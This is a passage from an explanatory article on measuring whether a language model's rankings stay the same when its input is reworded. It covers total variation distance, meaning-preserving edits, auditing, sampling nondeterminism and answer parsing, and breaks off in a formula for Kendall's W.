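# Measuring whether a language model's rankings stay the same when its input is reworded

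## What ranking invariance is and how a distance expresses it

Ranking invariance means that rewording a language model's input without changing the facts does not change how the model ranks a set of options. People now use language models to rank the likely causes of a fault or the products that might suit a buyer, and they want the order to depend only on the facts. Testing for invariance is hard because a model generates its answer by choosing each piece of text at random, with probabilities that depend on the prompt, so even the same prompt can produce different orders.

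A constructed example will serve throughout. A maintenance assistant built on a language model reads a report of a pump failure and ranks three possible causes, A, B and C, from most to least likely. An engineer submits the original report twenty times, each time in a fresh session, and then submits a reworded report with the same facts twenty times. The counts are invented:

| Ranking | Original report | Reworded report | Absolute difference |
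|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| ACB | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| BAC | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| BCA | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 8 |

### Why one answer per prompt is not enough

Asking once with each wording and comparing the answers does not show whether the rewording had an effect, because each answer is a single random draw. A difference between two answers could come from the rewording or from the draw. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) explain this problem in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* and call the approach common.

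Suppose the shares observed in the pump example were the model's true probabilities. Two runs of the original report would then agree with probability 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44, so an engineer who submitted the same text twice would get different rankings 56% of the time. One run of each report would agree with probability (0.6 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.34, and differ 66% of the time. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence that the wording mattered, since mismatches are nearly as common with no edit. A match is also weak evidence of invariance, because it would happen about a third of the time even though the two sets of probabilities differ.

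Real models can give different answers to the same question, even a simple one. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) asked gemini-3.1-flash-lite fifty times to name the best music album ever, without explaining its choice. At the lowest of their three temperatures (the setting that controls how random the answers are), 90% of the answers named *The Dark Side of the Moon* and the rest named one other album. At those rates, two answers would differ 18% of the time.

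### The terms

A *case* is one set of facts together with the items the model is asked to rank. In the pump example, these are the facts of the failure and the causes A, B and C. A *ranking* is the order in which the model places those items in one answer. A *run* is one fresh answer to a prompt. Runs of the same prompt may differ because of the random seed, the hardware or the service that hosts the model.

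The *ranking distribution* is the probability that a model gives each possible ranking for one exact prompt. It can't be observed directly, and twenty runs only give an estimate of it. Statisticians have long treated rankings as random draws. The Mallows model of 1957 starts from a central ranking and makes every other ranking less probable the more pairs of items it reverses. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) uses this model for rankings made by people and algorithms. The original pump counts happen to look like this, with ABC in the centre and the two rankings one swap away appearing 4 times each. The method below does not assume any such pattern.

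Rankings are easier to handle here than free text. As Rauba and colleagues point out, nobody can list the probability of every text a model might write, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and two texts can differ in wording while recommending the same thing. Three items have only six possible rankings, and five items have 120. Two answers that explain themselves differently but give the order ABC count as the same outcome. (Ten items already have more than 3.6 million rankings, so the advantage does not last.)

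A *meaning-preserving edit* changes the input without changing any fact relevant to the ranking. For example, it can turn "the pump stopped at 14:10" into "at 14:10 the pump stopped", but it can't drop the time if the time helps to tell A from B.

*Ranking invariance* means that a meaning-preserving edit leaves the ranking distribution unchanged, or changes it by less than a stated margin. Rauba and colleagues test the strict version, which allows no change at all. Garcia-Lorite and Merino use a looser version, in which the distributions stay "approximately stable". Most users probably care about the looser version, but it needs a numerical margin, which whoever runs the test should choose before seeing the counts. Either way, the result applies only to the model, case and edit tested, so an assistant whose rankings stay the same when the word order changes may still rank differently when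 a word is replaced with a synonym.

### Total variation distance

A margin only makes sense with a way to measure how far apart two distributions are. Total variation distance, or TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. With P for the ranking distribution of the original prompt and Q for that of the edited one,

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(r) − Q(r)|,

where the sum runs over every possible ranking r. The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no ranking in common. A ranking that appears in one batch and never in the other stays in the sum, with a share of zero for the batch that lacks it.

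For the pump reports the calculation goes as follows:

1. ABC fell from 12 to 8, a difference of 4.
2. ACB rose from 4 to 6, a difference of 2.
3. BAC stayed at 4, a difference of 0.
4. BCA rose from 0 to 2, a difference of 2.
5. CAB and CBA never occurred, so they add nothing.

Each count becomes a share when divided by 20, and the formula then halves the total, which amounts to dividing the summed counts by 40:

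(4 + 2 + 0 + 2) / 40 = 0.20.

This number is the fraction of the original answers that would have to change to turn the first batch into the second. Four of the twenty would have to change, two from ABC to ACB and two from ABC to BCA, which gives 0.20.

This 0.20 is a *plug-in estimate*, a distance computed using observed frequencies in place of the unknown probabilities. Even if the original report's true probabilities were exactly 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, a second batch of twenty runs would reproduce the counts 12, 4 and 4 only about one time in twenty. Two batches of the same report would therefore usually be some distance apart too, so we can't yet tell whether the 0.20 reflects the edit or chance.

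### Where ranked outputs occur

Some fault-diagnosis systems closely resemble the pump assistant. According to the review *LLM4Log* (2026), systems that look for the root cause of an incident in computer logs typically return a ranked list of suspects with supporting evidence. *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* (2026) describes a language model that ranks a short list of sensors in an industrial plant by how likely each is to be the root cause of a fault. The system calls the model only once per fault, which limits the computation needed. However, the operator sees only one draw from the ranking distribution and cannot tell how often the model would have put another sensor first.

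TV can also compare triage decisions, which place each item in a tier instead of ordering several items, because it applies to probabilities over tiers just as it does to probabilities over rankings. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) uses it this way for consumer complaints. Two systems each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social positions, and then those two systems and a third assigned the complaints to ordered tiers (no action, non-monetary action, monetary remedy). *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) compares which brands assistants recommend for requests such as "best CRM" and "top CRM" (software for managing customer relations), but not the order of those brands.

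Models also rank answers, including their own. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) has a model score its own candidate solutions and counts an error whenever an incorrect solution scores at least as high as a correct one. Counting these errors measures accuracy, which is separate from invariance. An assistant that answered CBA to every wording would be perfectly invariant, but it would be wrong every time if A had stopped the pump.

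### Leaderboards rank models

The rankings a model outputs are easy to confuse with a leaderboard, because researchers describe both as rankings that change under rewording. A leaderboard ranks the models themselves by their scores on a set of test questions, and the models don't have to rank anything to be on it.

Rewording can also change the order of models on a leaderboard. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on the original and reworded versions of three benchmarks (standard question sets). They compared the resulting orders with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, tau was 0.98 after synonym substitution and 0.99 after changes to sentence structure. On SQuAD (reading comprehension) and AMEGA (clinical guidelines), it was between 0.87 and 0.93.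 The 23 models form 253 pairs. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.98 means that two or three of those pairs switched order, and a tau of 0.87 means that about 16 did. One model, GPT-OSS-120b, rose from 14th to 9th on SQuAD when only the sentence structure changed.

The MMLU result also shows why a stable leaderboard is poor evidence that its models are insensitive to wording. Synonym substitution lowered the models' accuracy by 7.72 percentage points on average, but their order barely changed because most of their scores fell together. The edits themselves may explain some of that drop. One of the paper's examples changes the answer "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", which might also confuse people who have studied psychology.

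A ranking of models can also change when only the grader's instructions are reworded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a language model graded four other models under five paraphrases of its prompt. When it graded the correctness of answers to SQuAD v2, tau was 0.18, and GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third. The order never changed when it graded dialogue from MTBench. Four models make only six pairs, so reversing one pair changes tau by a third, and the disagreement on SQuAD v2 is smaller than the low tau makes it look.

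Model rankings can also depend on the type of rewording. *FormInv* (2026) ranked models by how often they failed on each of several families of paraphrase in mathematical problems. GPT-4o tied for first on paraphrases that changed the order of a comparison but came seventh on those that unpacked a definition. In the smaller of two samples, tau between the rankings for two families ranged from 0.06 to 0.84. The low end of that range is uncertain because the most extreme reversals involve families with only 24 and 26 items.

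An engineer cannot determine the pump assistant's stability from any of these figures, because that requires having one model rank the same items many times.

### The steps of a measurement

An evaluator chooses a case, fixes the model, its settings and the exact prompt, then writes a meaning-preserving edit and checks that it leaves the facts unchanged. They run the edited prompt in one batch and the original in two, with many runs per batch and a fresh session for each run. They reduce every answer to a ranking, count how often each ranking occurs in each batch, and compute the distance between the first original batch and the edited batch. They compare that distance with the *rerun baseline*, the distance between the two original batches. They also run a *fact-changing control*, which alters a relevant fact and so ought to change the ranking. If the ranking stays the same, its stability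 under rewording may only mean that the report in the prompt has little influence on the answer.

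## Writing edits that change the words and keep the facts

Meaning-preserving edits are hard to write because many rewrites that seem harmless drop a "may" or add a detail. If such an edit changes a model's ranking, the new ranking may be correct.

The pump example now needs an actual text. Suppose cause A is a worn bearing, B is a blocked inlet filter and C is a motor fault, and the original report reads:

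> The pump stopped at 14:10. In the 40 minutes before that, the bearing temperature rose from 60 °C to 85 °C and the outlet pressure fell by 0.5 bar. The operator heard a noise that may have come from the motor. A fitter last changed the inlet filter in March.

### Deciding which facts must stay the same

An edit needs to preserve the facts that bear on the ranking, even though it probably can't preserve the exact meaning ("dropped" sounds more sudden than "fell"). The engineer can list those facts: the rise in temperature, the fall in pressure, the period in which both happened, the noise and its possible source, and the date of the filter change. The engineer might leave out the time of day, since none of the three causes depends on it. An edit passes if a reader can recover every listed fact from the new text, stated with the same certainty, and learns nothing new that favours one cause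 over another.

The engineer has to write this list before the first run. Otherwise they could reject any edit that changed the ranking by deciding that it had also changed the meaning, and no result could count against invariance.

Order and emphasis can carry information too. People often put what they think matters most first, so a model that gives extra weight to the first sentence of a report may be reading it sensibly. If operators fill in a form with fixed fields, the order carries no information, but in free text it might. Two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether reordering a report changes its information, and they would then be testing slightly different properties.

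Benchmark studies can use a simpler standard because their questions have correct answers. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accept an edit if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes no information needed to reach it. This standard is too weak for a ranking of several possible causes, because an edit could leave the bearing as the best-supported cause but change the evidence that puts the filter ahead of the motor.

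### Kinds of edit, from least to most risky

The table gives an acceptable edit of each kind and a way for the same kind of edit to go wrong.

| Kind of edit | Acceptable version | How it can slip |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Each sentence goes on its own line | "Bearing temperature: 60–85 °C" reads as a range and loses the rise |
| Item order | The prompt lists the motor first and the bearing last | The letters stay where they were, so "A" now means the motor |
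| Synonyms | "Fell" becomes "dropped" | "Stopped" becomes "tripped", which in a plant suggests that a safety device cut the power |
| Syntax | "The inlet filter was last changed by a fitter in March" | "In the 40 minutes before that" moves and now covers only the temperature |
| Register or persona | "The pump packed up at 14:10" | "I'm new here, but I heard a noise" gives a reason to doubt the noise |
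| Full paraphrase | "The operator noticed a sound, possibly from the motor" | "The operator heard the motor making a noise" |
| Translation | A German version gives the pressure drop as "0,5 bar" | The translation back into English says "5 bar" |

Edits can be roughly ordered by how many words they change, from formatting, which usually leaves every word in place, to translation, which replaces nearly all of them. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a software tool with 68 kinds of edit in 11 families, and reports how often a language model judged that the edits in each family kept the meaning. Formatting edits always passed, and word-level edits such as typos and synonyms passed 74% of the time. Edits that put a persona or an emotional appeal in front of the text had low pass rates, because the judge reasonably read the addition as part of the message. The test used only six inputs, so these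 rates are rough estimates.

Synonyms are most likely to change the meaning in technical text. Kostić and colleagues told the model that wrote their synonym edits to keep specialist terms, but it replaced "Hierarchy of needs" anyway. They also had it list every word it replaced, which is worth copying because a person can check the list in seconds. They used fixed rules for syntax edits. For example, they changed a sentence from active to passive only if it had a subject and a direct object and its main verb was not "have". They changed only main clauses.

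Edits that are unlikely to change a question's meaning can still have a large effect on the model. Romanou and colleagues found that adding quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around a question cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by an average of 21.6 points across six multiple-choice benchmarks, taking the worst such edit for each, while paraphrases had no average effect. GPT-5 lost only 0.8 points from the formatting edits but 5.7 from paraphrases. An evaluator who skips formatting edits because they keep the meaning could miss the largest effect.

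### When an edit asks a different question

Some rewordings add a requirement. Jack and colleagues call a change from "best CRM" to "top CRM" cosmetic, but they count "CRM for SaaS startup under 50 people" as constraint-adding (SaaS is software sold by subscription). A company that small probably wants a cheap product it can set up quickly, so one built for large sales departments could rightly fall from first place to last. An assistant that gave the startup the same ranking it gave for "best CRM" would be ignoring the added requirement.

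Jack and colleagues also count a change of language or region as constraint-adding. That makes sense for shopping, where a question in French suggests a buyer in a French-speaking market, but the language matters much less when the question is about a pump.

Even some of their cosmetic examples change the task a little. "What are the best CRMs?" asks for several products, while "recommend a CRM" asks for one. The same can happen with the pump if "rank the causes from most to least likely" becomes "rank the causes in the order we should check them". B could then sensibly come first even if A is more likely, because a filter is quick to inspect.

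### Models change how certain a text sounds

Evaluators often ask a language model to write the paraphrases because writing hundreds by hand is slow, but the model may change how certain the claims are. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *From 'May' to 'Is'* by having five models rewrite 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model compared each original with its rewrite, without knowing which was which, and decided whether one sounded more certain.

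When asked only to paraphrase, the models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences. The radiology figures are probably the better guide for the pump, since a radiology report and a pump report each describe observations of one particular thing. But Belem and colleagues chose half of the radiology sentences because they contained a hedge or similar phrase, so the models might change the certainty of fewer sentences in a text with fewer hedges.

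Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In the pump report, raising certainty would change "may have come from the motor" to "came from the motor" and strengthen the case for C. Repeated rewriting can raise the certainty of more sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Each edit should therefore start from the original report, not from an earlier edit.

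When the model was told to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the certainty the same, the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty fell only from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases then became about equally common, so they roughly cancelled out in the average even though two in five paraphrases still changed the certainty. These rates are uncertain because the annotators agreed only weakly on how certain a sentence sounds, although the judging model matched their consensus better than the average annotator did.

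Asking for a smaller edit does not reliably preserve meaning either. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks do not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps" America is not ready. Claude Haiku, asked to fix only the grammar, dropped "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. The model had also seen an expert's suggestions for improving the essay, which may have encouraged it to go beyond grammar.

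### Checking an edit

The simplest check is a script that extracts every number, unit and date from both texts and reports any that appear in only one. Priest compared dollar amounts and years this way. The script would catch a change from 0.5 bar to 5 bar. It would miss a deleted "may", and it would miss a change to "the bearing temperature fell from 85 °C to 60 °C" because the original contains the same numbers. It would also raise a false alarm if an edit wrote 14:10 as "ten past two".

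For everything else, the evaluator needs auditors, who can be people or language models. They should not know which rankings the texts produced, because an auditor who knows that an edit changed the ranking will look harder for a changed fact. Priest's auditors had to list every factual difference by type, including amounts, dates, the order of events, responsibility, negation and certainty. They then rated whether each difference could reasonably change the decision.

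Checking an edit against a list of facts is safer than asking for a single verdict on whether two texts mean the same. The judge in Tran's study accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France", which is a different question. It also helps if the auditor is not the model that wrote the edit. Romanou and colleagues report that 99.8% of the edits they checked preserved all crucial information, but GPT-4o both wrote their paraphrases and judged them. People also checked paraphrases, and three experts labelled samples of the typos and other word-level edits most likely to damage a question.

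The evaluator can test the auditors by planting edits with known factual changes among the real ones and counting how many the auditors find. Priest required each auditor to flag at least 80% of the planted changes. Both of his model auditors did, but one then flagged 3.3% of the real rewrites and the other 11.7%. Some of his planted changes were large, such as a new documented bank error with a dollar loss, so passing the test does not show that an auditor would notice a subtle change.

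For the pump, better planted changes would delete the "may", change March to May or swap the two temperatures. The evaluator should also include a few pairs that differ only in line breaks, to catch an auditor that finds every planted change by flagging everything. If the auditors disagree about an edit, it is usually easiest to discard it and write another before any runs begin.

### Why embedding similarity is not enough

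Many tools check meaning with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes from a text. They compare the lists for the original and edited texts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, and accept the edit if the similarity is high enough.

Embedding similarity can't reliably show that an edit kept the facts, because a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes embedding models' trouble with negation to their training. The models learn what words mean from the words around them, and "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" share nearly all their words. In a worked example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a copy that changed "may be available" to "may very well be available". Negating one of the two sentences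 raised the similarity to 0.98.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a working system meant to flag rewritten instructions that no longer matched the original. It caught none of 56 edits that changed the meaning. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96, far above the alarm threshold of 0.60. A stricter threshold would not have helped, because the harmful edits scored between 0.83 and nearly 1 and the faithful ones between 0.87 and 0.99. The system did worst on changes from "must" to "should" and on changed quantities, both of which could easily occur in a maintenance report.

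Frias's test sets were small and had one annotator, and some embedding models did better than the one in this system. When the edits changed about the same number of words, the two best models scored a faithful paraphrase higher than a reversal in 79% to 90% of comparisons. But the best cut-off depended on how many words had changed, so no single cut-off worked well. An auditor can still use the scores to choose which edits to read first, starting with the lowest, but the high-scoring edits need auditing too.

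### Comparing types of edit at the same size

Types of edit also differ in how much text they change, which makes their effects hard to compare. Zhang and Guo (2026) tried to remove this difference in *AgentDiff*. They gave ten language models questions in arithmetic, harder mathematics and reading across several documents, and counted how often a model's final answer changed after an edit.

Their names for the two classes are confusing. They call paraphrases and synonym substitutions "meaning-bearing" edits, and reordering, formatting and added irrelevant sentences "presentation" edits. "Meaning-bearing" means only that the edit changes words that carry content. All five kinds of edit are supposed to preserve the correct answer, so the study does not compare edits that keep the facts with edits that change them.

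Zhang and Guo measured the size of an edit by *edit distance*, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled by length. For each combination of model, benchmark and prompting method, which they call a cell, they sorted the edits into ten bins by size. They then matched the two classes by taking as many paraphrases and synonyms as presentation edits from each bin. Averaged over 68 cells, paraphrases and synonyms changed the answer 19.69 percentage points more often than presentation edits did, and they changed it more often in 64 of the cells. Without matching, the average gap was 18.90 points, so size did not explain it.

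There are good reasons to doubt the 19.69. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote the paraphrases and synonym edits and a 7-billion-parameter model checked them, whereas fixed rules produced the presentation edits, which had to keep every number and unit. If some faulty paraphrases got through, part of the gap comes from questions whose meaning changed. When a second model re-judged 1,486 of the first judge's decisions, the two agreed only moderately, and the gap was positive in just 20 of 36 cells. Zhang and Guo also tested an eleventh model that they had kept out of the design. Its gap averaged 1.08 points in the four cells where they expected a gap and 0.38 in the two where they didn't.

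The study also didn't rerun the unedited inputs, so it's unclear how many answers would have changed without any edit. Random changes should affect both classes, so they are unlikely to explain the whole gap, but they make each class's rate hard to interpret.

### Recording the size and source of each edit

An evaluator should record the edit distance of every edit. Pump rankings that stay the same after edits to 2% of the characters may still change after a complete rewrite. A comparison between synonyms and paraphrases also needs edits of similar size, or at least similar length. Edit distance also matters, according to Tran, because a judge's verdict of "same meaning" is unimpressive if the text hardly changed.

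Edit distance doesn't measure whether an edit changes the facts. Changing "stopped" to "tripped" replaces only three characters in a report of about 260, a distance of roughly 0.01, but it may introduce a new clue. Putting each sentence on its own line changes about as many characters but no facts. A study should therefore give the edit distance alongside the auditors' findings, not in place of them.

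The evaluator should also save the exact text of each edit. As Tran points out, two studies reporting results for "typos" may have made quite different changes. His tool reproduces its rule-based edits exactly from a stored seed, but the rewrites it gets from a language model can differ each time.

The result also applies only to the kind of edits the evaluator sampled. A stable ranking across twenty synonym edits written by one model doesn't show how the assistant would handle a report from a tired operator or a translated one. The choice of writer can matter a lot. When Zhang and Guo had two different models write the edits for the same eight cells, the gaps from one writer barely predicted the gaps from the other (the correlation was 0.34, which could easily be chance with eight cells). If the engineer wants a conclusion about the reports that operators really send, the best approach is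 probably to have several operators write up the same failure from the same list of facts.

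## Collecting repeated rankings from the same prompt

Once the edits have passed their checks, the engineer can start submitting the original and reworded pump reports. The engineer should use each batch of runs to estimate the ranking distribution for one prompt, and the original and edited batches should differ only in wording. Keeping everything else the same is harder than estimating the distribution, because rankings vary for several reasons and the engineer controls only some of them.

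### Sampling and temperature

A language model draws each *token* (a word or part of a word) from probabilities that it computes by scoring every possible next token. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) gives the usual formula for the probability of token i, where y is a token's score and T is the temperature:

p(i) = e^(y(i)/T) / Σ e^(y(j)/T),

with the sum running over all possible tokens j.

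Suppose the pump assistant answers with letters only and, at a temperature of 1, starts with A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, as in the original counts. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between these probabilities, from 4:1 to 16:1, so A comes first 94% of the time. Doubling the temperature to 2 takes the square root of the original ratio, giving 2:1, so A comes first 67% of the time. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so the software picks the token with the highest score, which is called *greedy decoding*.

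The engineer should use the same temperature as the working assistant, because a result at one temperature may not hold at another. Testing at temperature zero can hide a large change or exaggerate a small one. For example, an edit that cut A's chance of coming first from 0.8 to 0.55 would still leave A first every time at temperature zero, while a cut from 0.51 to 0.49 would put B first every time.

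### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, though in theory it shouldn't. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reran identical prompts at temperature zero and found that gpt-4o-mini gave a different output about a quarter of the time and llama3.1-8b less than a tenth of the time. These figures count any change in the text, so rankings probably change less often. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) makes a similar point about automated processes, where a difference in output matters only if it affects a property the process uses.

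The variation starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 when it is added to 10²⁰, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

Rounding makes results differ between runs only if the order of the additions changes. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argue that the main cause of the differing answers is *batching*, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The group size depends on how busy the server is. The software adds numbers in a different order for different group sizes, so the engineer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. The researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature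 zero and got 80 different answers. When they switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the group size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

These rounding differences are tiny, but according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), they can change the chosen token when the two highest scores are nearly equal. They would be most likely to affect the pump assistant if A and B were almost tied for first, which is also when a harmless edit is most likely to swap them. The effects can still be large. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) summarises measurements in which accuracy on the same questions varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

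Rounding also matters at higher temperatures because it changes the probabilities from which the model samples. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a significant effect on probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none on those near 0 or 1. Short answers varied less because they contain fewer tokens that could change. An engineer could reduce this noise by asking for three letters with no explanation, but that would be a different task if the deployed assistant explains its reasoning before it ranks.

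### Provider updates and web search

A provider can also change the model or the way it runs without telling anyone. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) treats such changes as a property of deployed systems rather than as experimental noise. But in a test of rewording, an update between two batches can look like the effect of an edit.

If the assistant searches the web, its input can change even when the user's prompt stays the same, because two searches may return different pages. Amplifying's *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing* reports that repeated ChatGPT answers overlapped by 14.4% when they used web search and 31.2% when they didn't. Overlap here is the number of items two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. These are the site's own figures, and search may not have caused the whole gap, because ChatGPT may also search more often for questions that have no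 settled answer.

An engineer whose pump assistant looks up maintenance manuals could save the retrieved pages and supply the same ones in every run. This would isolate the effect of rewording on the model but miss any effect on the search, which might return different manuals for "dropped" than for "fell".

### What a fixed seed does

A *seed* is a number that starts the software's random number generator, and the same seed always gives the same sequence of random numbers. Fixing the seed therefore repeats the random part of sampling. Rounding and batching can still change the probabilities, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, so the same prompt and seed can give different answers on an ordinary server.

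Some server software removes this remaining variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of SGLang, a program for running language models, that gives repeatable answers above temperature zero when the user sets a seed for each request. This version was 34.35% slower on average. People who use a model through a provider usually can't choose the server software.

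Using the same seed for every run makes answers repeatable, which helps with debugging, but it defeats the purpose of collecting many answers. On a fully deterministic server, twenty runs with one seed would give the same answer twenty times, so the rerun baseline would be 0 and the distance for any edit would be either 0 or 1.

To see how misleading this could be, suppose the pump counts are the true probabilities and each seed produces one number between 0 and 1, which selects the whole ranking. (Real models draw a number for each token.) For the original report, a number below 0.6 gives ABC, one from 0.6 to 0.8 gives ACB, and a higher one gives BAC. For the reworded report, a number below 0.4 gives ABC, one from 0.4 to 0.7 gives ACB, one from 0.7 to 0.9 gives BAC, and a higher one gives BCA.

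A seed that produces 0.3 gives ABC for both reports, so the edit seems to have no effect. A seed that produces 0.5 gives ABC and then ACB, so the two batches seem to have nothing in common. The reports get different rankings for 40% of seeds, and no single seed gives the true distance of 0.20. The engineer should therefore use a new seed for each run and record it, or leave the seed unset.

### Running the prompts

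The engineer should fix the exact model version, temperature, length limit and system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's text), and record them with the date. The engineer should also turn off any memory feature, because it could let the model read its previous ranking and repeat it, even in a fresh session.

The engineer should interleave runs from the different batches. With twenty runs in each of the three batches (two original, one edited), the engineer can do twenty rounds, each containing one run from every batch in random order. An update after the tenth round would affect half of each batch. If the engineer instead ran both original batches on Monday and the edited one on Tuesday, an overnight update would look like an effect of the edit, and the rerun baseline would not reveal this because both of its batches ran on Monday.

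Studies don't always repeat the ranking of the original input. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rewriting a product description moves the product up in a language model's ranking. Its main experiment ranked the original descriptions once, stored the results and compared every later ranking with them. This saves many runs, but if the service changes after the first ranking, the effect of that change can't be separated from the effect of the rewriting.

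Their prompt is a good template for collecting rankings, though. It numbers ten products and requires the model to include each one exactly once and return only a JSON object (a standard format that software can read). The pump prompt could label the causes A, B and C and require a final line containing only the three letters. The prompt should list the causes in the same order in every run, unless that order is the edit being tested.

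### Turning answers into rankings

Some answers will break the format anyway. The engineer should decide how to handle them before the first run, and a script should apply the same rules to every batch. These rules would work for the pump:

| Answer | How to record it |
|---|---|
| "The most likely order is B, A, C" | BAC, because the extra words don't obscure the order |
| "A and B equally, then C" | A separate outcome: A and B tied, then C |
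| "A, B" | A separate outcome: A, then B, with C missing |
| "A, a leaking seal, B, C" | A separate outcome: ABC with an invented cause |
| "A, B, A" | No valid ranking |
| "I can't rank these without a vibration reading" | No valid ranking |

Breaking ties alphabetically would turn "A and B equally, then C" into ABC and make the model look more consistent than it is. Adding a missing C at the end is also risky because the model may have ruled C out or reached its length limit. Total variation distance can easily handle ties and incomplete rankings as separate outcomes because each one is another row in the table of counts.

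Many evaluators drop failed answers instead, which can hide a real effect. Suppose a second edit of the pump report produces ABC nine times, ACB three times, BAC three times and no valid ranking five times. After dropping the failures, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the same as for the original report, so the distance is 0. If the failures count as an outcome, the distance is (3 + 1 + 1 + 5) / 40 = 0.25. A user would notice that the assistant now fails to give a ranking a quarter of the time.

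Dropping failures can also make identical sets of rankings look different. Suppose a third edit gives the same counts as the original prompt, 12, 4 and 4, but the assistant adds a comment whenever it puts the filter first, and the script can't read those four answers. Without them, the shares are 0.75 for ABC and 0.25 for ACB, and the distance from the original batch is 0.20. Keeping the four in the total as failures also gives a distance of 0.20. The only solution is to recover the rankings, either with a better script or by having someone read the failed answers without knowing which prompt produced them.

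Retrying a badly formatted answer until it fits the format has much the same effect as dropping it. *Beyond Memorization* retries each query up to a fixed number of times after either a connection failure or a formatting error. Retrying after a lost connection is usually harmless because there was no answer to record, but replacing a badly formatted answer discards a result and changes the distribution of recorded answers.

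### Rerun variation in open-ended recommendations

Rand Fishkin of the market-research firm SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai collected 2,961 answers to 12 prompts asking for recommendations, on subjects from chef's knives to cancer hospitals. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, hundreds of volunteers ran each prompt 60 to 100 times on each of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search. ChatGPT and Google gave the same list of brands, in any order, less than 1 time in 100, and the same list in the same order appeared less than 1 time in 1,000. ECO (2026), a Portuguese news site, reports that Claude gave the same list in any order slightly more than 1 time in 100.

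Gumshoe.ai sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, so it had a commercial interest in the results. Fishkin disclosed this and said he had expected such tracking to be pointless. The study has not been peer reviewed. The volunteers also used their own settings, so some of the variation may come from differences between accounts rather than from rerunning a prompt.

These rates are a poor guide to the pump assistant because the requests were open-ended, so two answers could differ in which brands they named, how many and in what order. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* notes that some answers listed two or three options and others ten or more. ECO reports that ChatGPT and Claude named only nine Volvo dealers in Los Angeles but never gave the same order twice in 83 answers. Nine items can be ordered in 362,880 ways, but the pump's three causes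 can be ordered in only six, so twenty complete pump rankings must include repeats.

An open-ended list also has no fixed set of items. Google's answers named 211 different science-fiction choices in 99 runs. The evaluator has to decide whether "Sony" and a particular Sony model count as the same item, and that decision changes how often lists match.

Counting how often each item appears is usually more informative. When 142 people wrote their own requests for headphones for a travelling relative, Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55% to 77% of 994 answers. This suggests the brands named are fairly stable under rewording. But the requests probably differed in their requirements too, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

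### Rerun variation with a fixed set of items

Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, had models rank a fixed set of survey questions by how well each would predict a person's answer to a target question. Six open models scored each question from 0 to 100 in a separate prompt, and the researchers sorted the scores into a ranking. They repeated the scoring and sorting 100 times for each target question, or 30 times for the two largest models.

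They measured agreement between runs with *Kendall's W*, which is 1 when every run gives the same ranking and 0 when every item has the same average rank. For m runs of n items without ties,

W = 12S / (m² × (n³ − n)).

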